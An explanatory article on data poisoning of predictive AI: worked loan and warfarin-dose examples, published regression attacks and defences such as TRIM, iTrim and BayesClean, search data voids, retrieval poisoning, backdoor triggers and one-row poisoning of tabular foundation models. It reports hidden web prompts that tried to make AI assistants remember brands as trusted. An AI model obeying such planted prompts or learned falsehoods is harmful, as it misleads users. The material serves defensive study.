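# Data poisoning and data corruption in AI prediction systems: unreliable forecasts, planted falsehoods and inconsistent answers

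## How data reaches a predictive system and what can corrupt it

Predictive analytics estimates an unknown or future value from past records, such as the dose of a drug that a patient will need, the chance that a borrower will default, or the result of an election. Many predictive systems now use machine learning, in which an algorithm works through a large number of past cases, called the training data, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit those cases closely. Because the prediction rule comes from these cases and is not written by hand, anyone who can change the cases can change the rule. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with five partner agencies, starts from this point.

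Data corruption is any loss of accuracy in data, whether deliberate or accidental. Data poisoning is deliberate corruption, in which someone adds or alters data so that a system that learns from it or reads it gives wrong outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards body NIST, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The taxonomy doesn't cover accidental corruption, which can make predictions just as wrong.

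### The path of one record

For example, a bank may want to predict which loans will fail. A record in its files holds the applicant's yearly income, the amount borrowed, the town, and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which the bank adds when the loan ends.

The bank's record begins with a form, which an outsider can corrupt most easily by stating a false income. A clerk can also mistype a true one. If the bank buys extra records or downloads a public collection, strangers have written part of its data. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) list the usual ways attackers introduce poisoned data: taking part in open data collection, slipping samples into a crowdsourced set, releasing a tainted dataset for free, and using insider or illicit access.

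Once the record is in storage, an employee or intruder with write access can alter the income or the label. Metadata, the notes on what each column means and how it was collected, can also be lost by accident, so users may no longer know whether the figures in an "income" column are monthly or yearly.

Staff and scripts then clean the file. They remove duplicates, fill gaps, convert units and check labels, and each step can introduce a fault. NSA points to near-duplicates, which a simple search misses because they differ only in formatting, an abbreviation or a typing error. A borrower who appears three times counts three times in training. Security researchers call an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker can alter the data but not the labels. A loan applicant, for example, controls what goes on the form but not the label "repaid", which is added later. The same restriction arises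 naturally in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared service but antivirus software labels it.

An insider can tamper with the code during training, or a supplier can provide a ready-made model with a hidden fault. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning, and an audit of the bank's records would not reveal it.

The finished model then computes a probability of default for each new application, which has no label yet. A false income at this point gives a false prediction for that applicant, but an accidental change in the data feed can affect every new applicant. The NSA gives the example of a feed that switches from miles to kilometres without anyone adjusting the model. Similarly, if the bank's income field switched from yearly to monthly figures, every new applicant's income would appear to be a twelfth of its real value.

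The bank then files the new application with its outcome and trains on it next time. Systems that update themselves continuously shorten this loop to days or minutes. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, less than 24 hours after launching it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Vassilev and colleagues include both cases in their short list of real-world poisoning, and in both the attackers used the same access that ordinary users have.

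### Training data and live input

Live input is the data that a finished system reads when it predicts or answers, such as a new loan application, a sensor feed, a row in a table or a web page. A false value in training data, by contrast, can keep affecting predictions after it is deleted. Suppose a firm forecasts next month's sales as the mean of 100 past figures. Ninety-nine are true and average 50, but the other is a false figure of 5,050, so the forecast is 100 instead of 50. The model stores only the mean, so if someone deletes the false figure a week later, the forecast stays at 100 until the mean is recalculated.

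Larger models behave the same way, except that one record shifts a great many parameters slightly and nobody can identify the part that came from the falsehood. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, treats this persistence as the basic difference between poisoning a model and tampering with its inputs. Engineers are developing machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training records, in some versions without full retraining.

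False live input does not change the model's parameters. It immediately affects every prediction that uses it, and once someone deletes it, the next prediction is what it would have been without it, although any loan the bank granted in the meantime stands. But the input can outlast its deletion in two ways. The system may have stored it for the next round of training, as the bank does, or saved it to its own memory. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports that Microsoft researchers found 50 distinct hidden prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make AI assistants remember a brand as a trusted source. Taking down the page with the prompt would not clear a note that an assistant had already saved.

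### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

NIST's taxonomy classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning, makes outputs worse in general until the system is useless. The crude method is label flipping, such as swapping "repaid" and "defaulted" on as many of a bank's loan records as possible. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but may have to alter a large percentage of the records, and the drop in the model's measured accuracy usually reveals the attack.

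Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen cases. An attacker might add records that closely resemble one particular firm, all labeled "repaid", so that the bank's model approves that firm and treats all others as before. Overall accuracy barely changes, so routine monitoring doesn't detect the attack. The NIST report calls such attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The classifier trained on those images then gave the attacker's label to any image with the patch. In the bank's case, the trigger could be a loan amount that ends in 137. The attacker has to control both the training records used to plant the trigger and the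 later application that contains it.

Terms for poisoning are not used consistently. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) divides poisoning into availability attacks and integrity attacks and counts backdoors as integrity attacks, while *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which also draws on NIST's taxonomy, treats a backdoor as a form of targeted attack. Success rates for "targeted" poisoning in two papers may therefore measure different things. NIST defines poisoning as an attack on training and has other names for most tampering with live input, but the same document uses "knowledge base poisoning" for planting false documents where a finished system will look them up. The broader usage is more convenient when a single falsehood can enter through either training data or live input.

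### Poison share and poison count

The poison count is the number of poisoned items, and the poison share is that number divided by the size of the dataset. A hundred false records are 1% of ten thousand and 0.001% of ten million.

How far a given false value moves an average depends on its share of the data. If the false sales figure of 5,050 is mixed with 9,999 true ones that average 50, the mean rises only to 50.5. For the same reason, one remedy NSA suggests is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, provided that there are few poisoned examples to begin with.

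Most models learn more than a single average, though. If the bank's model in effect keeps a separate estimate for each town, and one town has four honest records, a single false record makes up a fifth of the model's data on that town, and ten million records from other towns do not dilute it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on such subgroups, in which the amount of poison needed is proportional to the size of the subgroup. A backdoor is the extreme case, because a well-chosen trigger appears in no honest record, so no clean data contradicts what the model learns about it. This may partly explain a result from Anthropic, quoted by ITPro, in which a near-constant number of poisoned samples was enough to poison language models of different sizes.

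Whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of items matters in practice, because systems take in more data every year. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for efficient training. No developer can commission or read that much text, so developers scrape it from wherever they can. Many public collections are only lists of links to other people's servers, and in most cases no single body controls all the data behind a large model. If a developer goes from 1,000 websites to 2,000 of similar size, any fixed batch of poison makes up half as large a share of the data, but the number of sites where a stranger might plant it roughly doubles. Growth therefore protects the developer if the attacker needs a fixed share. If a fixed number is enough, growth helps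 the attacker, who needs no more poison than before and has more places to plant it, while a filter has to find the same few items among more data.

### Language models, retrieval and data voids

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. It is trained on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. Developers build chatbots by training such a model further on a smaller set of good answers. Training gives the model tendencies to continue sentences in certain ways, not a table of facts that an editor could correct. If a false statement recurs in the training data, the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

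In retrieval, software searches the web or a private collection when a user asks a question, then gives the model the passages it finds along with the question so that it can base its answer on them. Vassilev and colleagues note that this changes what the system can draw on without retraining. It also makes every page the search can reach a potential input to the model. A planted page can carry commands as well as claims, because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

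A planted page is more likely to be seen when few decent pages compete with it. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) coined the term "data voids" for search terms with little relevant material, or with mostly bad material. They contrast "basketball", which has a vast number of decent pages, with Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the town's name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone with a new website and a little search optimisation could reach that first page fairly easily. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led anyone to look beyond the first page.

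News can create a data void within minutes. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. In the first hours after the attack, manipulators used Twitter and Reddit to tie the town, and then the gunman, to the left-wing label "Antifa", and they influenced the first page of search results. Closing a void requires someone to write good pages, because new bad pages can replace any that are deleted.

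A data void resembles the small-town problem in the bank's model. Poisoned pages may be a negligible share of the whole web, but they can be nearly all the pages that match an obscure query. Golebiewski and boyd wrote about search engines, before chatbots with retrieval were common. Retrieval starts with a search, so it probably has the same weakness, and a chatbot's user sees a fluent paragraph instead of ten links whose poor quality might have been visible.

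### Disinformation, error and inconsistent answers

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads in order to deceive, while an error is false without that intent. An identical false record changes the model's parameters by the same amount whether or not it was meant to deceive, but deliberate falsehoods are distributed differently from errors. Clerks who mistype incomes will sometimes type too much and sometimes too little, and over many records a good part of this cancels out. A deceiver chooses falsehoods whose effects add up and puts them where the checks are weak. Mohus and colleagues, who work on image generators, show how little else such a change has to alter. Applied to the bank, their method would swap the outcomes of a repaid loan in one town and a default in another. The total number of defaults and the number of loans per town stay the same, but after enough swaps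 the second town looks safer than it is.

It is hard to tell deliberate poisoning from accidental corruption from the outside. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change in a system's performance suggests drift, in which a model becomes outdated as the world changes, while abrupt change suggests an attack. But the agency's own example of miles turning into kilometres is abrupt and innocent, and an attacker who knows the rule can make changes gradually. Copying can also hide the intent behind a text. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, *Newsweek* ran a headline that attributed the Antifa claim to far-right media, but search pages cut the headline off before the attribution. A system that collected the shortened version would have taken in disinformation from a publisher that was reporting on it.

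Corrupted data can produce wrong answers, and it may also produce unstable ones. The term "inconsistent output" means different answers to the same question and covers three situations.

A typical loan model returns the same figure for the same application every time, but a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a chatbot repeats a false claim in 30% of runs, a tester who asks once has a 70% chance of missing it, and one who asks five times in separate conversations still has about a 17% chance.

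A system's answers can differ across languages because the training text and the pages it can retrieve also differ. A topic with thousands of reliable pages in English may be a data void in a smaller language, with few or no reliable pages, so the system can repeat a false claim in that language that it would reject in English.

A model's answers can also differ across versions. Retraining or adjusting a model can remove a falsehood or introduce a new one, so a test result applies only to the version tested. If the system retrieves pages to answer questions, the test date matters too, because the pages can change even when the model doesn't. None of these differences proves that anyone has tampered with the data. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will give the same wrong answer every time, so consistent answers don't prove that the data is sound.

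## False records in a model that sets drug doses

Warfarin, a blood thinner, has a narrow safe range. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots to form, and the right dose can differ more than threefold between patients. Doctors can estimate a starting dose with an equation fitted to the records of past patients. According to the review *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*, these equations come from linear regression, and researchers check them on a smaller, similar group of patients before use. The arithmetic is short enough to trace one false record's effect on the predicted dose.

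### One false record among six

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, plus a constant. With a single input x, the prediction is a straight line, b + wx, where w is the slope and b the constant. The software squares the gap between the recorded and predicted values for each record, and looks for the b and w that make the average of these squares smallest. Because the gaps are squared, a gap of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the average as a gap of 1.

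Suppose five true records, each giving an input and a dose, are (1,2), (2,4), (3,6), (4,8) and (5,10). A line with slope 2 passes through all five and predicts a dose of 10 for an input of 5. Someone then adds the false record (5,0). The old line misses this record by 10, which gives a total squared error of 100. A line with slope 0.75 and constant 2.5 has a total squared error of 62.5, the lowest of any straight line, so the software now uses it. The prediction for an input of 5 falls from 10 to 6.25.

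| Record | Prediction of the new line | Gap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 3.25 | −1.25 | 1.56 |
| (2,4) | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| (3,6) | 4.75 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| (4,8) | 5.50 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| (5,10) | 6.25 | 3.75 | 14.06 |
| (5,0), false | 6.25 | −6.25 | 39.06 |

The new line is wrong for four of the five true records, which are unchanged. Its doses are too high for patients at the low end of the range and too low for those at the high end. The effect of a false record depends on its position as well as the size of its error. A record 10 units too low at an input of 3, in the middle of the range, would have lowered the whole line by about 1.7 and left the slope at 2.

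A false record does less damage in a larger dataset. If each of the five true records appeared a thousand times, a single (5,0) would lower the prediction at 5 only from 10 to 9.994. Real dosing data contains similar oddities. *Striking the Perfect Balance* (2025), which uses 5,700 Warfarin records to study privacy, excludes one patient with a recorded dose of 315 mg a week, about ten times the median. Whether this was a typing error or a very unusual patient, it would have raised a plain average of the 5,700 doses by only about 0.05 mg.

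### Choosing false records to do the most harm

Random errors can be surprisingly harmless, even when there are many of them. *SoK* (2024), a study of security risks in health-care AI, randomly flipped labels in the training data of six models that predict disease risk. With a tenth of the labels wrong, the accuracy of one model, a decision tree, fell by nearly 10%, while that of the other five barely changed. These models predict categories rather than numbers, so the results are only a rough guide to how careless record-keeping would affect a dosing model.

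Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied what happens when an attacker selects the false records with care. Theirs was, by their account, the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They considered only indiscriminate poisoning and described the attack as an optimisation problem with two levels. On the inner level, the victim trains a model in the ordinary way on true and false records together. On the outer level, the attacker looks for the false records that make the resulting model as wrong as possible:

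choose P to maximise W(V, θ̂), where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(T ∪ P, θ)

Here P is the set of false records, T is the set of true training records, and θ is the model's parameters, which in the example above are the slope and the constant. L is the training error, and W is the error of the trained model on a set V of clean records. The two levels make the problem difficult because any change to a false record also changes the model the victim trains. But for linear regression, calculus gives the exact effect of each change.

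The researchers used three public datasets: 5,700 warfarin patients; 887,383 loans from the lending site Lending Club, for which the model predicts the interest rate; and 1,460 houses with their sale prices. They cut each dataset to 1,400 records and trained the model on a third of those, about 470. They then raised the share of false records from 4% to 20% in steps of four percentage points. At 20%, there were a little over a hundred false records.

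Most of the results concern ridge regression and LASSO, two common variants of linear regression that penalise large weights so that a model with many inputs doesn't fit noise. In the worst case, with false records making up no more than 20% of the training data, poisoning multiplied a model's mean squared error by 155.7. Earlier attacks were designed for models that predict categories, and they kept each false record's label fixed. Jagielski and colleagues also let the attacker adjust the number that the model learns to predict. On house prices, with 20% false records, this helped make the error 6.83 times as large as under an adapted version of an earlier attack. Poisoning affected the loan model less. A straight line fits the loan data poorly even without poisoning, and the researchers suggest that false records have more effect where the true ones lie close to the line.

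For Warfarin, they also converted the errors into doses. The figures below are for a poison share of 20%.

| Share of patients | Change in dose, LASSO | Change in dose, ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | at least 37.20% | at least 31.54% |
| 75% | at least 93.49% | at least 87.50% |
| 50% | at least 139.31% | at least 150.99% |
| 25% | at least 224.08% | at least 274.18% |
| 10% | at least 358.89% | at least 459.63% |

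In their introduction, Jagielski and colleagues give 93.49% as the average change for 75% of patients. Their table lists it as a quantile, so it is the smallest change in that group, and the average is higher. An increase of 139% would raise the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. At a poison share of 8%, or about 40 false records, the change was still 75.06% for half of the patients.

The attacker in these tests knew the training data and the type of model. When the researchers instead built the false records from a different sample of Warfarin patients, the attack did slightly more damage. On house prices under ridge regression, the same change cut the attack's effect by about half.

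A developer would easily notice errors this large by comparing the model's doses with the known doses of a separately collected group of patients, as the makers of dosing equations are supposed to do. This check is much weaker if the test patients come from the same poisoned collection. A smaller attack may be more dangerous in practice than one that doubles most people's doses, because it would be harder to notice.

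### TRIM: fit, discard, refit

Statisticians had methods for handling bad records long before data poisoning became a concern. Huber regression gives large errors less weight than least squares does. RANSAC fits the model to random samples of the records and looks for a fit that is close to most of them. RONI, which comes from spam filtering, rejects a record if adding it makes the predictions noticeably worse.

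None of these methods was reliable against the optimised attack. On house prices, the attack multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60.22. Switching to Huber regression multiplied that error by a further 3.28, and RONI raised it by 18%. RANSAC reduced the error, but only to 4.66 times that of the clean model. According to Jagielski and colleagues, these methods work by finding records that stand out, and many of the false records resembled true ones.

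Their own defence, TRIM, needs an estimate of how many records are false. It fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until the error stops falling. In the six-record example, with one record to discard, the first fit gives the line with slope 0.75. The false record (5,0) has the largest squared error, 39.06, so TRIM drops it. Refitting to the other five gives slope 2 again, and the prediction at 5 returns to 10. The five true records now have no error and (5,0) misses the line by 10, so the next pass keeps the same five and the procedure ends.

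When there are many false records, TRIM may need more than one pass, because the first line can be so far off that some true records have larger errors than some false ones. Once TRIM has removed the records with the largest errors, the line usually moves closer to the truth, and the next selection is better.

The published version of TRIM starts from a random selection of records rather than a fit to all of them. In the example, five of the six possible selections of five records lead to slope 2. The sixth leaves out the true record (5,10), and the best line through the remaining five is flat, at a dose of 4. The omitted record is the farthest from this line, so TRIM keeps excluding it and never reaches slope 2. Trying several starting selections and keeping the result with the smallest error would solve the problem here.

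Jagielski and colleagues proved that the best possible selection of records keeps the error within 1.25 times that of the clean model when there is at most one false record for every five true ones. This guarantee holds for ordinary regression and for most of the true records, but not necessarily all of them. It may not cover the selection TRIM makes, because TRIM can stop before finding the best one, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find it.

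In the experiments, TRIM did far better than the guarantee requires. The defended models' error was never more than 1% above that of the clean models. For house prices under LASSO it was 6.42% lower, perhaps because TRIM also removed some unhelpful true records. A run took about 0.02 seconds on the Warfarin data. Repeated refitting is quick for a few thousand patients, but not for billions of web pages.

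### A smaller attack and an unknown poison share

TRIM's results depended on the researchers giving it the number of false records, which a real defender doesn't have. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) made this objection in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* and returned to the Warfarin data with a much smaller attack.

Müller and colleagues set the share of poisoned records at 2%, about what one dishonest contributor could add. Their data comes from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium, a group of research centres that pooled their patients' records. They count 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. According to the review *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, the consortium had 22 research groups in 11 countries. If one person could alter everything a group sent in, that person could poison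 about 4.5% of the data on average.

The simulated attacker knew nothing about the model and had only a smaller set of similar records. The false records paired realistic patients with doses from the wrong end of the permitted range. Across seven types of model, the median of the mean errors rose from 8.49 to 11.07 mg a week. The number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one, a common standard for an acceptable dose, fell by about a fifth. Müller and colleagues report that mean error rose by at most 31%, although their table shows a 32% rise for LASSO.

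Huber regression was almost unaffected. Its error rose only from 8.40 to 8.46, although it had made matters worse in the 2018 house-price test. The false records probably explain the difference. A record that pairs a realistic patient with an absurd dose has a very large error, and Huber regression limits the influence of such records. The optimised records of 2018 were harder to tell apart from true ones. A defence's success against one attack may therefore be a poor predictor of its success against another.

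To show how much TRIM depends on a correct guess of the share of false records, the researchers poisoned the Warfarin, loan and house-price data at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guesses from 0% to 10%. If the guess was too low, some false records stayed in the training data. If it was too high, TRIM also removed true records, and predictions for new cases got worse again.

Their improved version, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of guesses at the number of false records and measures the error on the records that remain. In the six-record example, removing no records leaves an average squared error of 10.4. Removing one brings it to zero, and removing a second changes nothing. The sharp drop followed by a flat stretch shows that one record was false. iTrim picks the first guess after which the error hardly falls.

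On the Warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim brought the errors of the seven models to between 0.98 and 1.03 times their clean values. The largest remaining rise was 3%, down from the original 31%. The median model lost no acceptable doses. Müller and colleagues also tested iTrim on 26 datasets, where it consistently beat a version of TRIM given a cautious overestimate of the poison share. A run took 1.6 minutes on average.

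### False records inside the normal scatter

iTrim needs a sharp drop in the error to recognise the right guess, and the drop occurs because the false records lie far from the line. Real measurements scatter around any line, and an attacker can hide false records within that scatter. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested this idea. Their simulated attacker tries to increase the model's error and to avoid detection at the same time, and a single setting decides how much each aim counts.

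An attacker who uses stealthy records has to add more of them and accept a smaller error. In the six-record example, if the false record is (5,8) instead of (5,0), it lowers the prediction at 5 by 0.75 instead of 3.75. Adding more copies lowers the prediction further, but never below 8. In the experiments, stealthy records also harmed undefended models less than crude ones did.

The researchers used four datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances, and raised the share of poisoned data from 0% to 45%. They justified such high shares with the example of sensors, where many devices of the same make have the same security hole, so an attacker who breaks into one can break into the others with little extra effort. This argument applies less well to patient records from many separate hospitals.

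The defences against these attacks often made predictions worse. The researchers tested TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, which removes records that have an unusually large influence on the model's parameters. Even when the attacker made no attempt to hide, some defences helped only when the share of false records was below about 15%, and made predictions worse above that. When the attacker put most weight on stealth, most of the defended models did worse than models with no defence. In a simple artificial example, TRIM began to miss false records when their share reached about 24%, although the researchers had told it exactly how many there were.

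Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that past some point the false records pull the line so far towards themselves that the true records have larger errors. A defence that discards records with large errors then discards true ones. But their setup may account for part of the damage. They set the defences to reject 40% of the records regardless of how many were poisoned, and Müller and colleagues had already shown that TRIM gets worse when it removes too many. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test iTrim, which looks for a sharp drop and probably would not find a clear one among stealthy records.

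Warfarin was not among the four datasets either, but there is reason to think a model that sets warfarin doses would be vulnerable. According to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, genes and the other known factors explain only about half of the variation in dose between patients. True doses are therefore widely scattered around the predictions of any dosing equation, so a false dose can easily look normal.

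The same researchers proposed a defence called BayesClean, which doesn't need an advance estimate of the share of poisoned records. It uses a Bayesian form of linear regression, which gives each record a range of plausible values as well as a single prediction. The width of the range reflects both the noise in the data and the model's uncertainty about its parameters. False records that don't follow the pattern of the true ones tend to widen the range. BayesClean keeps records close to the prediction, marks those further out for inspection and rejects the most distant.

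In the experiments, BayesClean was about as good as the other defences against crude attacks when the share of false records was low. It did better than most of them once the share passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. The cut-offs were strict, at 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations from the prediction, and the researchers also rejected the marked records, so the method must have thrown away many true ones. The attacker did not know which defence the victim was using, so these tests can't show how much better an attacker who had studied BayesClean might do.

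DUTI, an older defense that uses a small set of trusted records to find suspicious ones in the rest of the data, also did well on three of the four datasets. It did poorly on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records. For a drug-dose model, the trusted records would be patient records that a hospital had checked by hand.

### Simulated attacks and real ones

All of these results come from simulations in which researchers added false records to copies of public datasets and measured the errors. No patient received a dose from a poisoned model. The dosing figures also do not account for the doctor, who would see an implausible dose before prescribing it.

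Müller and colleagues write that poisoning has been observed in real life, but the two works they cite for this are research papers that develop attacks, one on malware detectors and the other on image classifiers. The NIST taxonomy describes real attacks on spam filters and a chatbot. None of the papers on regression describes a real case of someone poisoning a dosing model.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) drew on 41 security studies to construct eight attacks on hospital systems, all of which they label as projections, not documented incidents. They also argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough for an attack to succeed, however large the dataset is. Their evidence for this comes mainly from image and language models, and it shouldn't be applied to a dosing equation, where true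 records dilute false ones.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would commonly need 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning, and possibly years where privacy rules prevent staff from comparing records across patients or institutions. A dosing model that had become 30% less accurate would look much like one fitted to poor data, so its users would have little reason to suspect an attack.

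## One false row in a table read at the moment of prediction

A false record can't change anyone's dose until the hospital refits its dosing equation. Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of predictor for tables, need no refitting. They take the past cases and the new case together as input, so a false row can change the next prediction.

### Prediction without training on the task

Developers train a tabular foundation model once, in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the procedure for TabPFN, one of the best-known examples. A program generates an artificial dataset and splits it into rows given to the model with their labels and rows whose labels it has to predict. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions and repeats the process with a new dataset. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts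 the number of datasets at about 130 million. The model learns a general method for predicting missing labels from labelled rows, without training on data about real loans or patients.

To predict whether an applicant will default, a bank gives a trained model the new application and a table of past loans with their outcomes. Researchers call this table the context. The model's parameters stay fixed. The software may still have a "fit" command, but *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) points out that in TabPFN this command only stores the data. The context therefore holds the same records as ordinary training data, but the model reads them as input when it makes a prediction.

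*TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports that the newest version of TabPFN ranks first on seven benchmarks and accepts up to a million rows. Prior Labs makes TabPFN and took these measurements itself.

### The weight a false row needs

When TabPFN chooses between labels, its last step is a weighted vote. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the rule. Each context row receives a weight that depends on how well it matches the new row in the model's internal representation. The weights add up to 1, and the probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that carry it:

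p(label) = sum of aⱼ over all rows j with that label

*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) calls this a learned form of nearest-neighbour retrieval, because the rows the model treats as similar dominate the result.

Suppose an applicant will default, and the genuine rows give 90% of the weight to "defaulted" and 10% to "repaid". Someone then adds a copy of the application labelled "repaid", which receives a share w of the total weight. If the genuine rows divide the remaining 1 − w in the same proportions as before, the total for "repaid" is w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.9w. This exceeds one half when w is above 0.4/0.9, about 44.4%. In a context of 2,400 rows, that is more than a thousand times the share each row would get if the weight were divided equally.

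### An experiment on 30 datasets

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested how often such a copy succeeds on TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2, an open-source model described in *TabICLv2* (2026). The study is a single-author preprint, and Alparslan has published his code and measurements.

The simulated attacker can write to the table that supplies the context and knows the target row, for instance because it is the attacker's own application. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. The 30 public datasets cover subjects such as credit, mammography and spam, and all have two possible labels and only numerical columns. Alparslan kept only datasets on which both models already did well. He cut each to at most 3,000 rows and held back a fifth for testing, which left contexts of 432 to 2,400 rows.

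He drew 1,480 targets from the test rows. For each target, he replaced one to five random context rows with exact copies of the target that carried the wrong label. In a control arm, he replaced the same rows with copies that carried the right label, so any difference between the two arms had to come from the label. He counted only targets that the model had predicted correctly without any copies, 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN. He also trained three conventional models on the same altered tables. The figures below are the average shares of correct predictions that became wrong.

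| False rows | TabICL | TabPFN | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% | 99% | 52% | 2% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 7% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 9% |

Even five false rows made up at most 1.2% of a context. The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. One false row flipped every target in a dataset of brain-wave recordings and none in a dataset of pulsars, although three false rows flipped every target there too.

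Copies with the right label turned only one correct prediction wrong in the whole experiment. Adding one such copy also fixed 79% of TabICL's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN's.

Seventeen targets already had a genuine, correctly labelled duplicate in the context, and one false copy flipped none of their predictions. In *TabPATE* (2026), Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues used this resistance to attack privacy. The number of mislabelled copies needed to flip a prediction reveals whether a person's record is already in the table. Their defence replaces the real rows with a synthetic context built under differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record. That limit might also weaken a single false row, but they designed the method to stop privacy leaks.

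Alparslan argues that the models' predictions are sound inferences from forged evidence. The models follow the label of the copy, respond more strongly to more copies and give weight to genuine duplicates that contradict the copies. The argument is convincing where the columns almost determine the label, because an exact match is then excellent evidence. It is less clear for noisy data. TabPFN separated the classes about equally well on two datasets, credit and jannis, but one false row flipped 15% of its correct predictions on credit and all of them on jannis. One row should not count for so much if the labels in jannis are partly random, but perhaps it should if they follow a complicated pattern that the model has only half learned. The experiment doesn't show which is the case.

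### What changed inside the two models

The TabPFN targets that flipped when one false row was added had started close to the worked example, with genuine rows giving the wrong label 11% of the weight on average. The false row should therefore have needed about 44% of the weight to flip the prediction, but it received 31%. If the genuine rows' weights had stayed in the same proportions to each other, the wrong label would have reached only 39%, too little to change the prediction.

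The wrong label won because weight also shifted among the genuine rows. Those with the wrong label rose from 11% to 45% of the total weight, and those with the right label kept only 23%. Before the vote, TabPFN passes all the rows through 24 layers, and each layer changes every row's representation according to the context rows. A false copy can therefore alter how well other rows match the target. Alparslan's measurements do not show whether the target's representation changed or those of the genuine rows did. With three false rows, the simple account fits better because the copies held 72% of the weight and in most cases could have won alone.

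TabICL ends with a small neural network instead of a vote. The network turns the target's representation, a long list of numbers, into a prediction. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that a simple rule reproduces most of TabICL's choices between classes. The rule averages the representations of the rows in each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the target's representation. One false row among hundreds would hardly move such an average, and in Alparslan's tests the averages barely moved.

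The target's representation moved instead. Treated as an arrow, the representation of a flipped target turned by roughly 39 degrees with one false row and by about 59 with five. Before the attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to an average target had the wrong label. For flipped targets, one false row raised this to almost 21. The averaging rule is still only an approximation. About a quarter of the targets that one row flipped remained closer to the average of the correct class, because the final network uses the whole representation and not just its angles to two averages.

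In this part of the study, Alparslan measured weights and angles without changing them. Biloš and colleagues intervened in an older version of TabPFN, making it spread its attention evenly over the context rows at the layer where the vote forms. Accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, so the weighting matters there. They also tried to lower accuracy in general by corrupting contexts, for example by flipping the labels of the most central rows. According to Alparslan, this reduced accuracy by only a few percentage points. A false row does the most harm when it is exactly where the attacker wants a different answer.

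### Models that do need training

The random forest was easier to flip than either foundation model because of its settings. Each of its 100 trees trains on a random sample of rows, drawn with replacement, that has about a 63% chance of including any given row. The tree then splits its sample until every final group has only one label. Any tree that has drawn the false copy puts the identical target in the same group and predicts the false label. About 63 of the 100 trees do this, a majority. The 16 targets that one false row did not flip all had a genuine duplicate.

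Logistic regression fits one weight per column using all the rows together, so a single row has little effect on the fit. It was also the least accurate of the five models. Its average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random row of one class above a random row of the other, was 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN.

CatBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its predictions flipped about as often as TabICL's, but on different datasets. These rates can't be used to rank the models in general, because Alparslan chose the datasets based on how the foundation models performed and left every model at its default settings.

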